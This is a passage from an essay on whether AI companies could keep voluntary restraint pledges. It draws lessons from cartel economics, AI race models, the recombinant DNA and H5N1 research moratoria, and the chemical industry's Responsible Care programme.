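Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) sets out the simplest version. If *n* firms share a monopoly profit equally, and a cheat can take all of it for one period before the others respond, then restraint requires a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five.

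This applies only partly to AI. A cartel member's share of the profit shrinks as members join, but a company gains just as much from avoiding a disaster when ten others avoid it too. The number of companies matters mainly because each additional company is another that could break the pledge. If each company independently has a 5 per cent chance of breaking its pledge in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 23 per cent with five companies and 64 per cent with twenty. A pledge that collapses at the first breach probably won't last long in a large group.

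*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that extra competitors can also make each company race harder. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A lab that succeeds early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but the danger it adds falls on every lab. With two labs, each devotes 11 per cent of its computing power to this research. With three, each devotes 50 per cent, and with four, 95 per cent, the most the model allows. These results assume that the industry's total risk at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab brings its own risk instead, individual labs may slow down as rivals join, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

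Gan concludes that labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to adopt the common share that maximizes their combined payoff, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But the labs in Gan's analysis choose a share only once and can't respond to a breach, so the result leaves open whether the threat of a race would make labs keep the pledge.

Companies may also value the same pledge differently, since a freeze keeps the leader ahead and the follower behind. Suppose the freeze is worth 4 a month to the leader and 2 to the follower, with *T* = 5 and *P* = 1 for both. With a three-month lag, the leader will keep the pledge if its discount factor is at least 0.63, while the follower's must be at least 0.91. To keep the follower in the pledge, the leader may have to offer it something, such as money or access to the leader's technology.

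Near-equality has its own dangers. In the formula Roussel and colleagues use for rival states, racing against a restrained rival multiplies a country's odds of winning by a fixed factor. If that factor is 4, a country level with its rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, while one that starts at 95 per cent gains less than 4 points. Near-equals also have less time to react. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

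### False alarms

In the game above, companies discover cheating late but always correctly. Real companies would often have only hints, such as a rise in a rival's electricity use or a surprisingly good product. Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled this problem in 1984 for firms that fix prices. As Levenstein and Suslow explain it, a firm sees the market price fall but can't tell whether a rival has secretly sold more or customers have bought less. If the firms ignored low prices, cheating would be safe. So they respond to an unexpected fall with a price war, and these wars break out even though nobody has cheated.

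Suppose, for example, that in any month when both companies hold back, there is a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, and that a breach raises the chance of an alarm to 60 per cent. With *d* = 0.95 and the usual payoffs, the pledge would be worth 60 to each company if monitoring were perfect.

| What follows an alarm | Value of the pledge to each company | Does it deter cheating? |
|---|---|---|
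| A race for ever | 33.8 | Yes |
| A three-month race, then restraint | 51.5 | Yes |
| A two-month race, then restraint | 53.7 | No, so the companies would not get this value |

The permanent race deters cheating, but the companies lose nearly two thirds of what they gain by cooperating, because a false alarm eventually triggers the race. A three-month race is just long enough to deter cheating. If an alarm were equally likely with and without a breach, no punishment would deter cheating, however long it lasted.

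However, short punishments are riskier in AI than in pricing. Firms can raise their prices again after a price war, but three months of racing leaves both companies with more capable models, perhaps ones that no one knows how to make safe. It may therefore be worth spending a good deal to check whether an alarm is true before reacting to it.

### Agreements that no court enforces

Many cartels were illegal, and even legal international cartels generally couldn't enforce their contracts in court. Antitrust law may also restrict what AI companies can agree among themselves. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed a wide range of studies and found that cartels lasted 3.7 to 10 years on average, depending on the sample. The ten-year figure comes from Japanese export cartels, which the state actively supported. Individual cartels varied more widely. Among international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s,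 many lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted four to six years, and a few lasted decades.

The record is biased because researchers can study only known cartels. Prosecutors chose some of the samples, and nobody knows whether undetected cartels last longer or shorter than detected ones. Still, the record shows that such agreements don't always collapse at once.

Levenstein and Suslow found that new competitors and bargaining problems broke up cartels more often than cheating did. High prices attract newcomers who never joined the agreement, and when conditions change, the members have to renegotiate who gets what. Similarly, a pause by the leading AI companies gives everyone else time to catch up, and a limit on computing power may need revising as researchers learn to do more with less. American sugar refiners handled changing conditions by meeting every week to settle points their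 agreement had left vague and to close loopholes as members found them.

Members of successful cartels also preferred to monitor each other rather than fight. In several European cartels, they sent regular sales and production reports to a Swiss company, Fides, which returned only the combined figures. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, members shared monthly sales figures. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less, and it did so the following year, which corrected the breach without ending the agreement.

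*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) tested which arrangements helped modern international cartels survive. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were much less likely to break up, while retaliation for suspected cheating made a break-up more likely. The paper concludes that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." This is consistent with the theory that the threat of retaliation deters cheating, because a successful threat never has to be carried out, and cartels that resort to retaliation may already be in trouble. But the finding gives little support to a pledge that relies on retaliation alone.

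A larger difference between cartels and AI pledges is that a cartel earns its members money every month it lasts, and a member that cheats normally gains some extra sales rather than permanent control of the industry. Cartel evidence therefore applies best to pledges made while no company is close to a decisive lead.

Laboratory experiments allow cleaner comparisons. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) studied groups sharing a resource that individuals are tempted to overuse, as with a fishery. Some groups could only talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could only sanction one another. A third set talked once and could then impose sanctions repeatedly. The paper presents its results as evidence that people can make credible commitments under strong temptation without an outside authority to enforce them. Ostrom later took part in a computer experiment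 in which players collected tokens from a common pool. Its main finding, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), was that talking did more good than penalties.

Talk is less effective when some users of the resource are outside the conversation. In *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*, Schmitt, Swope and Walker let some players make agreements face to face while outsiders drew from the same pool. The outsiders responded strategically when the group cut back. Group members broke their agreements more often when monitoring was imperfect and they could blame the outsiders for the overuse. A pledge among a few AI companies would have the same weakness if no one could tell whether a leap in capability came from a signatory or from a company that never signed.

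### What AI race models assume

Not all models built specifically for AI imply that companies should know more about each other. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams.

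If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds ε/*n* to the team's expected loss from disaster, because each of the *n* teams would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to zero and 60 per cent.

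If every team knows every capability, the chances at full enmity rise to 67 and 83 per cent, because a leader with a close runner-up cuts safety to stay ahead. This need not count against monitoring a pledge, because the teams in the model act only once and have promised nothing, so they can use the information only to judge how hard they have to compete. In a repeated game they could also use it to check whether others have kept their word. An inspector who reported only whether a company had stayed within an agreed limit might let rivals check this while revealing little about how good its models were.

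*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises and sanctions to a model of a race between AI developers. Pairs of developers compete over about 100 rounds for a large prize. Working safely reduces a developer's earnings each round. Working unsafely is 1.5 times as fast but may end in a disaster that wipes out that developer's gains. Before the race, the two can agree to work safely. If one breaks the agreement, the other can slow it down, but doing so slows the punisher too. A developer that made no promise faces no sanction. In a simulated population of 100, developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

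When the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, developers as a group do better by working safely, but without agreements or sanctions they tend to race. In the lower part of that range, the most successful strategy is to pledge to work safely if the other side also commits, race if it doesn't, and punish a partner that cheats. Sanctions produce more safety when they hurt the cheater much more than the punisher. When they hurt both equally, some developers make the pledge and break it. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

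The model counts only the developers' gains and losses, so it treats unsafe racing as better for everyone when the chance of disaster is below 33 per cent. In the model, a disaster harms only the company that took the risk, which may be realistic for a failed product but not for a loss of control over AI. The sanction also depends on one company being able to slow another's research, which AI companies can't ordinarily do. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a violator's public reputation instead, and using legal contracts to enforce the agreement.

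## What do the research moratoria in biology show?

Competing biologists have several times agreed to stop experiments they could have continued. These agreements test the theory better than laboratory games can, because the biologists had careers and discoveries at stake. The best known agreement concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies.

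### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1970 Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford, planned to splice DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterial virus and put the combination into bacteria. *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (Cook-Deegan, 1997) reports that a colleague telephoned to dissuade him, fearing that the bacteria might spread harmful genes. Berg dropped the experiment, but his decision didn't bind anyone else. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had made gene splicing much easier, and other scientists were asking for their plasmids, the small rings of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them were planning the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up.

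Scientists took the first collective step in June 1973, when most of those attending a Gordon Conference, one of a series of specialist scientific meetings, voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. In a letter, the meeting's chairs wrote that certain hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public (Singer and Soll, 1973). They suggested that a committee study the problem and recommend guidelines if necessary, but didn't ask anyone to stop work.

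The Academy's committee, with Berg as chairman, did ask. On 26 July 1974 its eleven members published a letter in *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), urging scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** building plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. This included plasmids combining resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
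- **Type 2:** linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA that can copy itself.

The committee worried because the usual host for such experiments, the bacterium *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. The letter asked scientists to weigh carefully any plans for a third kind of work, joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but didn't ask them to wait.

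The Berg letter set no end date for the pause. It asked scientists to hold off until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". To that end, it asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. The two pioneers, Boyer and Cohen, both signed, so other laboratories could stop without falling further behind them.

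The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, with about 150 participants. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the organisers' summary, concluded that most of the work should go ahead under safeguards that matched the estimated risk. The safeguards included four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with air locks. Researchers also proposed using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, which the organisers thought could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Three kinds of experiment remained off limits: those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, those using toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

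So the pause lasted seven months for most of the work. On the day the conference ended, NIH's new committee adopted the Asilomar draft as interim rules for federally funded research. NIH (1976) issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, had been told that he might break environmental law by releasing them before completing an impact statement. He released them anyway, partly because, as he recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists".

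### Who complied, and how anyone would know

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the voluntary moratorium as "universally observed". Cook-Deegan says, more cautiously, that no violations of it are known. The difference matters because nobody was inspecting laboratories, so violations could have gone unnoticed.

Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that every laboratory complied and that two secretly did not. If each breach had a 30 per cent chance of ever coming to light, the chance that both stayed hidden would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Hearing of no breaches would then raise the outsider's confidence in full compliance only from 50 to 67 per cent. If each breach had a 90 per cent chance, that confidence would rise to 99 per cent. The actual chance that a breach in 1974 would have come to light is unknown,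 but a case from three years later suggests that it wasn't close to 90 per cent.

Under the 1976 guidelines, researchers could put mammalian genes only into plasmids that NIH had certified. In January 1977 the advisory committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but the NIH director had not yet certified it. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), heard of the approval by telephone. He apparently didn't know that certification was a separate step, and he used pBR322 to clone the rat insulin gene. He and his colleagues learned of the mistake on 4 February, but they went on examining the clones until early March.

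William Rutter, the head of the department, then telephoned NIH's deputy director. Rutter later testified that he meant to convey what had happened "but not to create a need to disclose" it formally. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, but the group kept the purified DNA. In May the group announced that it had cloned the gene. It wrote in its paper that it had used a different plasmid, which NIH had certified only three weeks before the group submitted the paper.

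The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other researchers were asking how UCSF had finished so quickly under the rules when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. The NIH office that administered the guidelines apparently learned of the breach in September from a reporter for *Science*. By then the laboratory had known for seven months, and NIH's own deputy director had known since March.

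Most of the details were established only 18 years later, in December 1995, when a federal judge in a patent case found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February and had published data from the uncertified plasmid as if they came from the certified one. The judge relied largely on Walter Gilbert, who led the rival Harvard group and had compared the published DNA sequences with Ullrich's notebook. The judge also ruled that the researchers' conduct made the patent unenforceable, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the choice of plasmid wouldn't have mattered to a patent examiner.

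The breach put nobody in danger, because pBR322, which NIH certified in July, turned out to be safer than the plasmid that the rules allowed. But the case still makes the clean record of 1974 harder to rely on. Scientists in that race got credit only by publishing, which gave competitors a date to question and data to check, yet the truth still took years to emerge. An AI company that broke a pledge by using a forbidden model in its own research could benefit without publishing anything.

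Commercial interest also affected what the researchers did once they knew of the mistake. Within two weeks of confirming that it had the insulin gene, the UCSF group was in talks with the drug company Eli Lilly and the young biotechnology firm Genentech. The judge found that commercial interests drove the group's continued use of the results. The first mistake was probably innocent, and the incentive to conceal it came later, when the gene was valuable.

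Cook-Deegan describes one other confirmed breach, which was deliberate from the start. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow of two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. His university had not approved the experiment, and rejected it the day after he completed the second treatment. He had told the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. Rumours spread among blood specialists, and a newspaper broke the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach NIH's report on the affair to new grant applications.

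A third case shows how much power a funder has, though it turned out not to be a breach. Charles Thomas of Harvard said openly that he thought the dangers of recombinant DNA were imaginary. When NIH couldn't find a required agreement in its files, it suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months. The investigators concluded that he had followed the safety rules throughout. So at least one scientist followed rules he thought pointless while his funding depended on them. In the earlier voluntary phase, scientists who thought the danger was real had a further reason to comply.

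### Companies that NIH did not fund

The guidelines at first bound only laboratories that took NIH money. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded, but the guidelines still did not bind private companies that paid for their own work. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that covering all research in the country would take a new law. Fredrickson counts twelve bills in that Congress. Two got through committee, but none reached a floor vote. A milder 1980 bill, which would have required companies to notify the government of their work, got no further.

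*Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* explains that the government had no legal power to impose the guidelines on a private laboratory. Instead, the government offered to examine a company's patent application faster if the company certified that it complied with the guidelines "either in whole or in part". The health secretary also asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to extend the guidelines to private research under their existing powers.

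*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) reports that most companies had decided by 1982 to comply voluntarily. That is encouraging for a rule that no one could enforce, but it doesn't show that the companies did comply. They had little reason to refuse openly while Congress and several cities were considering stricter rules, and they needed regulators' approval for any drug they hoped to sell. Complying was also becoming easier. By July 1981 NIH had exempted research that used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which accounted for about 80 per cent of all studies when NIH began relaxing the rules for it in 1980.

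AI companies today are in much the same position as those private laboratories, except that they do most of the leading work. In the 1970s the leading researchers depended on a public funder that could cut off their money, and the companies that trailed them followed the funder's rules.

### The influenza pause of 2012

Nearly four decades after the Berg letter, influenza researchers announced a pause of their own. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that they modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it but seldom passed from one person to another. In 2011 the laboratories of Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it spread more easily between mammals. They wanted to learn which mutations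 to watch for in nature. A US advisory board on biosecurity feared that someone could use the details to make a weapon, and in December it urged the journals to leave them out.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. According to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), it covered research leading to H5N1 viruses that were more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. Anyone in the field could tell whether an experiment was covered. The end of the pause was less clear. The pause was meant to give governments and scientists time to find "the best solutions for opportunities and challenges that stem from the ..." (quoted in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), and it would have been hard for anyone to judge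 whether they had found them.

The researchers extended the pause when the 60 days ran out. After almost eight months, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had met the conditions for restarting and others were close. The original signatories and one more scientist declared the pause over on 23 January 2013, a year after it began, and no breach of it has come to light.

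The two leading groups gave up less than the length of the pause suggests, although scientists impressively kept a 60-day promise for a year. Both groups had finished their most important experiments before they stopped. The advisory board reversed its position in March 2012, and the journals published both papers in full that May and June, during the pause. Fouchier and Kawaoka therefore got credit for the discovery while new work in the field was on hold. They were also each other's most obvious rivals, and both had signed the pledge.

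The same people also judged whether their own condition had been met. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" in CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* agreed that such an analysis was still missing, though it credited the pause with better explanations of safety precautions and closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits. Asked why the researchers hadn't waited for the United States to finish its review, Fouchier replied that this might take years: "So, how long do you want us to wait?" (Greenfieldboyce, in *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*, reports the exchange.)

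Kawaoka and Fouchier had made the same promise and ended it on the same day, but when they could resume work depended largely on their funders. The letter ending the pause said scientists should not restart in countries that hadn't yet settled their rules, and NIH was still working on its own, so Kawaoka's experiments stayed on hold. Fouchier also had NIH money, but he had other funding and a permissive government, so he planned to resume within weeks the part of his work that NIH didn't pay for.

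### When the government stops paying

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Such work is called gain-of-function research. The government could only ask scientists with other funding to stop. The pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later let 10 of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS.

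NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a new review system. Under that system, agencies referred proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen to a panel of federal officials, who weighed the risks and benefits before the agency decided whether to fund them. Agencies referred only a few projects in the first five years, so the system's effect depended heavily on which proposals they thought qualified.

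On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. It also ended funding for such research in countries including China and Iran. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science money for up to five years. Trump gave officials 120 days to write the new policy and asked them for a plan to cover privately funded research. NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

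A funder can enforce a pause like this without persuading anyone that it is right, but only on the research it pays for. In an older American case, federal rules barred funding for research on in vitro fertilisation unless a particular ethics board had reviewed it. The board ceased to exist in 1980, so the review requirement became a funding ban that lasted until 1993. The research continued in private clinics. Cook-Deegan quotes a congressional agency's finding that the ban had removed the government's most direct way of influencing how the field developed.

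This is a warning about end conditions as well as money. If a pledge lasts until an outside body gives its approval, and nobody keeps that body going, the pledge may last much longer than intended. Those who made it would then have a reasonable excuse to abandon it.

### Heritable gene editing

Changes to the DNA of sperm, eggs or early embryos can pass to later generations. By 1997 Germany had made such changes a crime, Britain's licensing authority could not permit them, and NIH's committee said that it would "not at present" consider proposals. Cook-Deegan describes a technique that none of these rules clearly covered. To spare a child an inherited disease, doctors would move the nucleus of the mother's egg into another woman's egg. A daughter could pass on the change, but the method used no recombinant DNA, so it fell outside the NIH committee's remit. A rule that precisely defines the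 forbidden act can therefore fail to cover a new way of reaching the same result.

Gene editing became far easier after 2012. In 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, strongly discouraged any attempt to use it to make heritable changes in people. That December the organisers of an international summit said such attempts would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Neither group set an end date or controlled research funding.

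In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators said that he had raised the money himself and avoided supervision. Several American scientists had known about the project but had not spoken out publicly. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison.

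Most scientists refrained from creating edited babies, just as most had followed the rules on recombinant DNA. After reviewing the earlier cases, Cook-Deegan had concluded that moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals". How reassuring this is depends on what one violator can do. Cline and He harmed their own reputations and put their patients at risk, but neither gained a lasting lead over other scientists. If a single AI company could gain a decisive advantage by cheating, near-universal compliance wouldn't be enough.

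### Was Asilomar just short and cheap?

| Case | Who controlled the money | Scope and end date | How visible a breach was | What rivals stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Mostly public funders, which had not yet made compliance a condition | Two types of experiment. No fixed date, but a meeting due early in 1975 | No inspections, though publishing the results could expose a breach | A few months' lead on a discovery |
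| NIH guidelines, from 1976 | NIH for most of the research. Companies paid for their own | Detailed rules with no end date, relaxed from 1979 | Poor. Reporters exposed both known breaches | Scientific priority, and soon patents and company shares |
| Influenza pause, 2012–13 | Public funders, especially NIH | One kind of work on one virus. 60 days, extended to a year | Fairly high, with few laboratories and a need to publish | Little, since both leading groups had signed and had their results |
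| US gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | The US government | Three kinds of virus. No fixed date | Good for funded projects, poor for others | A lead for laboratories with other money |
| Calls against heritable gene editing, from 2015 | Nobody in particular | Clear act, vague conditions, no date | Low until someone announced a birth | Fame for being first |

The table makes it hard to dismiss the explanation that Asilomar succeeded because the moratorium restricted scientists very little. It stopped two types of experiment for seven months, and a meeting was already planned to decide what came next. Meanwhile, molecular biologists could do other experiments, including some kinds of gene splicing. Cook-Deegan compares the moratorium to asking racing drivers to "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag", and thinks that scientists would have broken the later guidelines more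 often if those had been more burdensome or less flexible.

A simple example shows why an expected end helps. Suppose a laboratory gains 1 unit for every month it gets ahead by cheating, and expects to lose 8 units from damage to its reputation, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. It will keep to a seven-month pause, because it could gain at most 7 units by cheating. The possible gain shrinks as the pause goes on, and after five months it is only 2 units. If the pause is open-ended, the laboratory will cheat as soon as it expects to wait more than eight further months, however long it has already waited.

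As shown earlier, a pledge between companies unravels if they know when their competition will end, because nobody can punish a cheat after that date. The scientists of 1974 would still need grants and the goodwill of colleagues after their pause ended, so they could still be punished for breaking it.

Fredrickson's remark that the agreements were losing their hold by 1976 fits well with the explanation that restraint held because it was short and asked little of scientists. The breach at UCSF fits too, since researchers there had been competing day and night to clone the insulin gene while the committee that approved plasmids met only four times a year. The strongest evidence against this explanation is that the guidelines lasted for years and most scientists still obeyed them. By then, however, NIH could withhold grants, and it was relaxing the rules as the danger came to look smaller.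 The guidelines therefore show that restraint can last when a funder enforces it and the restrictions keep easing, but not that competitors would keep a voluntary pause for years while the potential rewards grew.

If AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, the need for a pause and the temptation to break it would both grow over time, the opposite of the trend in the Asilomar case. A pause would be closer to Asilomar if companies stopped one clearly described kind of work while they solved a defined technical problem, as biologists did by developing weakened bacteria. But there is no guarantee that AI companies would find such a solution in seven months.

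### Did scientists restrain themselves to keep regulators out?

Critics of Asilomar saw it as a way for scientists to keep control of their own field, and a good deal of evidence points to that motive. The participants were mainly molecular biologists, and the few reporters present had agreed not to publish until the meeting ended. Some scientists resented Fredrickson's decision to hold a public hearing on the guidelines. In February 1977 he invited leading scientists to NIH to read extracts from the proposed laws, including their heavy penalties, and a strong lobbying campaign against legislation followed. Cook-Deegan calls confidence in scientists' ability to regulate themselves arguably the most important reason Congress lost interest.

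Rutter's telephone call with NIH's deputy director took place in March 1977, while Congress was considering the first bills without knowing about UCSF. Had the news come out that spring, it might have led to a stricter law. NIH was trying to prevent such a law while also policing the guidelines, which gave it a reason not to look too hard for breaches.

However, the scientists themselves had told the public about a danger few outsiders had heard of, and had asked a government agency to write rules. Those rules were also stricter than necessary. Fredrickson blames the molecular biologists who drafted them for not consulting experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. In 1981 Baltimore and a colleague proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties, but a working group set up to review the rules disagreed.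 Johnson reports that NIH's committee published a modified version of Baltimore's proposal that December, but in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 for a rival version that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The feared hazards never materialised, so a rigid law would probably have held back useful research for little benefit.

The wish to avoid regulation doesn't by itself make a pledge less credible. Scientists soon understood that a breach could lose them public trust and lead to the laws they feared, so even sceptics had a reason to comply. This incentive works only while the threat of legislation is real and someone outside the field can discover a breach. The wish to avoid regulation can also give everyone inside the field, including a friendly overseer, a reason to keep a breach quiet.

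## What does industry self-regulation show about which pledges companies keep?

After an accident or a scandal, companies in an industry often adopt a common code of conduct, partly to behave better and partly to persuade governments not to pass stricter laws. The molecular biologists of the 1970s had similar motives, but a public funder soon enforced their rules, while many industry codes have no such enforcer. Some of these codes cover factories that must report their pollution to the government, so researchers can check whether companies that signed behaved better than those that didn't. The companies mostly promise to do their usual work more carefully, which is a smaller sacrifice than stopping it. If they don't keep such promises, a restraint pledge with equally weak enforcement deserves even less trust.

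### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 or so members made most US chemicals, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. All members had to adopt it.

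The programme's six codes contained more than 100 practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes told companies what procedures to have but not what results to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a company could meet it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

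King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires from large factories instead of those self-assessments. The reports covered 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and type. The companies that joined Responsible Care started out dirtier than their peers and then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was small compared with the normal ups and downs in a company's emissions (about a ninth of a standard deviation a year).

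Members didn't start cutting toxic emissions much faster after the programme began, either. Their yearly rate of reduction rose by about 2 percentage points after 1990, compared with about 11 for other companies. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped most among companies that hadn't joined, by drawing critics' attention to them.

### Did the programme fail, or did the wrong companies join?

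Comparing a programme's members with other companies can mislead because companies choose whether to join. Suppose members cut their pollution by 2 per cent a year and other companies by 4 per cent. The programme may have made its members complacent, or it may have doubled their progress, if they own older plants that would have cut pollution by only 1 per cent a year without it. This selection problem can also make a programme look more effective than it is, if the companies that join would have cleaned up anyway.

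King and Lenox tried to remove any lasting differences between companies by comparing each one with itself at different times. Members still seemed to improve more slowly than nonmembers, but the gap could easily have been due to chance. Only companies that joined or left during the period help estimate the effect of membership this way, and there weren't many. The sample had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

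In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked instead for what economists call an instrument, something that would push a company into the programme without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to pollute less in Louisiana, so a change there probably comes from the programme. The method fails if a cleaner process that Dow develops in New Jersey spreads to its other plants.

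An early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership didn't reduce pollution per employee on average. In some of its calculations, members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. The final version, from 2013, used 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year. The estimate changed so much between versions that its exact size doesn't deserve much confidence. But neither version shows members cutting pollution faster than non-members, and King and Lenox's results don't either.

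Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. The two results are compatible, because members may have kept the parts of their promise that were in their own interest. An explosion is hard to hide and wrecks the company's own property, whereas a company may lose nothing by letting its emissions gradually rise.

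### What outside certification added

In 2002 Responsible Care responded to its critics by announcing a new management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an outside body instead of grading itself.

Two studies tested whether this helped. Both compared the change among members after 2005 with the change among other chemical companies over the same years, to cancel out lasting differences between the groups and trends that affected both. Both also adjusted for the fact that companies chose whether to join. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects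 of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect. But a certifier can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste even if the company hasn't reduced any. Similarly, if an auditor certified only that an AI company had a process for deciding when to pause, outsiders still couldn't tell whether the company would pause.

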